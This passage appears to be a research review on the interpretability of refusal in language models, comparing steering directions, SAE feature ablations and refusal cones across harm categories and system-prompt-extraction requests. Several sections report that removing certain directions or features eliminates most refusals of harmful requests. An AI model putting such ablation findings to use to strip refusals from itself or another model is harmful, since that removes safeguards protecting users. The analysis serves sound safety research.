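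The ceiling calculated from samples of one category is slightly too high in some cases. SORRY-Bench has only 50 hate-speech requests in this grouping, so two samples of 32 must share at least 14.

The reference point at the other end isn't zero, because the researchers subtracted harmless prompts from the same pool for these kinds of refusal. Suppose the averages for two kinds of refusal are $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{c}$, and the harmless average is $\mathbf{b}$. If all three have the same length and are perpendicular, then

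$$\cos(\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{b},\; \mathbf{c}-\mathbf{b}) = \frac{\|\mathbf{b}\|^2}{\sqrt{2}\,\|\mathbf{b}\| \cdot \sqrt{2}\,\|\mathbf{b}\|} = 0.5$$

Two unrelated kinds of refusal could therefore have a similarity of 0.5 because the researchers compared both with the same harmless prompts. Real averages won't be exactly perpendicular, so 0.5 is only a rough guide. But the similarities between harm categories are all well above 0.5, while those between harm and other refusals average 0.48.

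Even four harm categories are coarse. The crime category covers 19 of SORRY-Bench's 44 finer categories, presumably including fraud and system intrusion. Averaging over them could hide the differences that matter most for comparing refusals of weapons, cybercrime and fraud requests.

### Similar effects, different explanations

The researchers added each of the eleven directions to the model's activations, and every one eventually made the model refuse almost everything. They describe the directions as a single control knob, because strengthening any of them increases refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together.

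The directions' effects are most similar at strengths where the refusal rate can hardly rise any further, but some directions need more strength than others to produce high refusal rates. At the highest strength in Gemma, every direction made the model refuse at least 88% of harmless prompts. At less than a third of that strength, the four directions unrelated to harm made it refuse 38% to 40%, while the others made it refuse 56% to 82%.

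The refusals also differ in the reasons the model gives. The researchers steered each model on 25 harmful prompts per direction and had a language model classify the replies. With the directions for human-like questions and unsupported requests, Gemma always refused by citing its own limitations. With the four SORRY-Bench directions, all three models cited safety or ethics in 72% to 100% of refusals. Judged by these broad categories of explanation, refusals of different kinds of harm again look much more like one another than like refusals made for other reasons.

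Removing directions gave less consistent results. In one test, removing a direction derived from safety prompts eliminated most of Gemma's refusals of harmful requests but left 34% to 45% of its refusals in categories unrelated to harm. This is consistent with something other than harm contributing separately to refusal.

In a broader test on pooled prompts, removing the direction for any single kind of refusal stopped at most 14% of Gemma's refusals, even when the direction was derived from harmful requests. Removing directions built from a mixture of all eleven kinds stopped 46% on average, which suggests that the mixtures captured something the individual directions missed. The main text gives a much higher figure for the mixtures, but that figure matches an appendix result for a direction built differently. The tests consistently show that the direction for one kind doesn't contain the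 whole refusal mechanism, but they don't reliably measure how much the kinds share.

### The case for two mechanisms

Khindkar and Povarova make the strongest argument for separate refusal circuits. They used harmful requests about topics such as nerve gas, phishing and counterfeit money, and self-reference requests to reveal the model's system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions. Gemma 2 9B refused both kinds.

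The researchers trained one linear classifier to separate harmful requests from ordinary questions and another to separate self-reference requests from the same ordinary questions. The two classifiers' directions at layer 20 were about 75 degrees apart. But each classifier had only ten prompts per category in a space of 3,584 dimensions, where many different directions separate the examples perfectly, so the researchers treat the directions as candidates. When they calculated the harmful direction by subtracting averages instead, it was about 47 degrees from the classifier's version, so much of the 75 degrees could come from the method.

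The interventions are better evidence. The researchers removed the 250 SAE features most associated with each kind of request and measured how often the model still refused:

| Features removed | Refusals of harmful requests | Refusals of self-reference requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful-request features | 55% | 100% |
| Self-reference features | 95% | 35% |

Each set of features mainly affected its own kind of refusal, and random features had no effect. A single circuit used in the same way for both kinds would not produce this pattern. However, the self-reference result partly reflects a change in wording. A language model classified most of the lost refusals as deflections, replies that changed the subject without revealing anything. Only 10% of the replies neither refused nor deflected.

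Both separate circuits and converging circuits could produce the results at layer 20. Khindkar and Povarova recognize this and repeated the experiment at layers 9 and 31, using a judge's score from 0 to 5 for how far the model complied:

| Layer | Harmful-request features, effect on harmful requests | Harmful-request features, effect on self-reference | Self-reference features, effect on self-reference |
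|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | +0.05 | Not stated | +0.35 |
| 20 | +0.85 | +0.05 | +0.20 |
| 31 | +0.75 | +0.65 | +0.20 |

The researchers argue that the different patterns across layers favor two circuits. But at layer 31 the features associated with harmful requests affected both kinds of refusal, as they would if the paths had converged. Many of the top features there respond to apologies and safety warnings, while those at layer 9 respond to subjects such as chemical reactions and step-by-step guides. This looks more like harm-specific processing followed by a partly shared refusal stage. The researchers tested only three of the model's 42 layers, on at most 20 prompts of each kind, and the uncertainty range for the +0.65 is 0.05 to 1.35.

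Another experiment separated how the model refuses from whether it refuses. Adding the harmful-request direction to self-reference prompts raised the frequency of words such as "harmful" and "illegal" from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, compared with at most 2.16 for random directions. The model still refused, but now explained that revealing its instructions could harm people. The reverse intervention had a much smaller effect. A shared decision to refuse can therefore coexist with separate features for the explanation. However, the word list also included general refusal phrases such as "I cannot provide".

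The study doesn't test whether weapons and fraud requests use different circuits, because it puts both in the harmful category. It shows that refusal isn't a single mechanism, but not how far the model divides it by type of harm.

### Refusal cones

In their 2025 work on the geometry of refusal, Wollschläger and colleagues offer another explanation for why so many directions can cause a refusal. According to Khindkar and Povarova's summary, several independent directions mediate refusal, as do whole regions of activation space called concept cones.

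A cone contains every direction that a researcher can make by adding a few basis directions $\mathbf{r}_i$ with weights that aren't negative:

$$\mathbf{v} = c_1\mathbf{r}_1 + c_2\mathbf{r}_2 + \cdots + c_k\mathbf{r}_k, \qquad c_i \ge 0$$

With two basis directions, the cone is a wedge. If strengthening any direction within the wedge makes the model refuse, two refusal directions could be far apart and still have the same effect. This fits the eleven directions in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, which differ in angle but all increase refusals.

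The basis directions of a cone could equally represent separate topics such as weapons and fraud, different ways of declining, or mixtures with no simple meaning. The weak clusters among Claude's recurring refusal features don't settle this question either.

Wollschläger and colleagues also found that perpendicular directions aren't necessarily independent. Later layers are nonlinear, so changing the activations along one direction can alter how the model responds to another. An angle of 70 or even 90 degrees between two refusal directions therefore doesn't show that they belong to separate circuits. To test that, researchers need to change the activations along one direction and check whether the other still has its usual effect.

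Training may also create divisions between kinds of refusal. Khindkar and Povarova report that Alagharu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with a special refusal token for each category and obtained separable directions for the categories. Two models could therefore differ in measured overlap because their developers trained them to refuse in different ways.

### Why the measurements disagree

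Much of the disagreement comes from how studies define a category. The studies that find the greatest separation compare harmful requests with requests the model declines for other reasons. When both categories involve harm, similar measurements show much more overlap. A refusal to explain nerve gas and a refusal to reveal a system prompt could use different circuits even if refusals of weapons and fraud requests converge early.

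Directions, features and components also measure different things. A direction combines many features, so two directions can differ because they contain different features or because they contain the same features in different proportions. Suppose that features are perpendicular and that each number below is a feature's contribution to one category's refusal direction:

| Category A | Category B | Cosine similarity | Jaccard overlap | Influence-weighted overlap |
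|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared feature 2, own feature 1 | Shared feature 2, own feature 1 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Feature X 3, feature Y 1 | Feature X 1, feature Y 3 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Each category in the top row has a feature of its own, but the directions are more similar than in the bottom row, where the categories use exactly the same features. A cosine similarity of 0.6 therefore can't be compared with a Jaccard overlap of 0.6, and neither gives the percentage of circuitry that is shared. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* similarly explains its results as different combinations of mostly shared features.

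Two refusal categories may also use the same MLP output channel for different features, since each channel contributes to many features. Their channel masks can therefore overlap even when their features don't.

The measurements also mostly cover the end of the path. The two studies of directions read activations just before the reply, and the channel masks reflect the reply's opening words. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* notes that its SAE analysis captures the point where the model commits to a response, rather than earlier features driven by the request. Refusals can overlap heavily at that point even if they barely overlap on the words "bomb" and "pension". Only the test of whether harm features drive refusal features directly measures the connection between the two stages.

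Finally, a model can carry information about the type of harm without using it to decide whether to refuse. Khindkar and Povarova trained a classifier on activations from just before the reply, and it distinguished harmful from self-reference requests perfectly in cross-validation. Similar success in separating weapons requests from fraud requests would be unsurprising even if the model refused both through one circuit, because the model needs information about the subject to write the rest of its answer, such as a refusal that mentions phishing.

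Only an intervention can show whether the refusal depends on this information, and even then the result can be misleading. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* cites work by Prakash and colleagues (2026) on refusal features that stay inactive until a researcher suppresses earlier ones. If a researcher suppresses the fraud features and such a backup takes over, the model will still refuse, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that it never used the fraud features.
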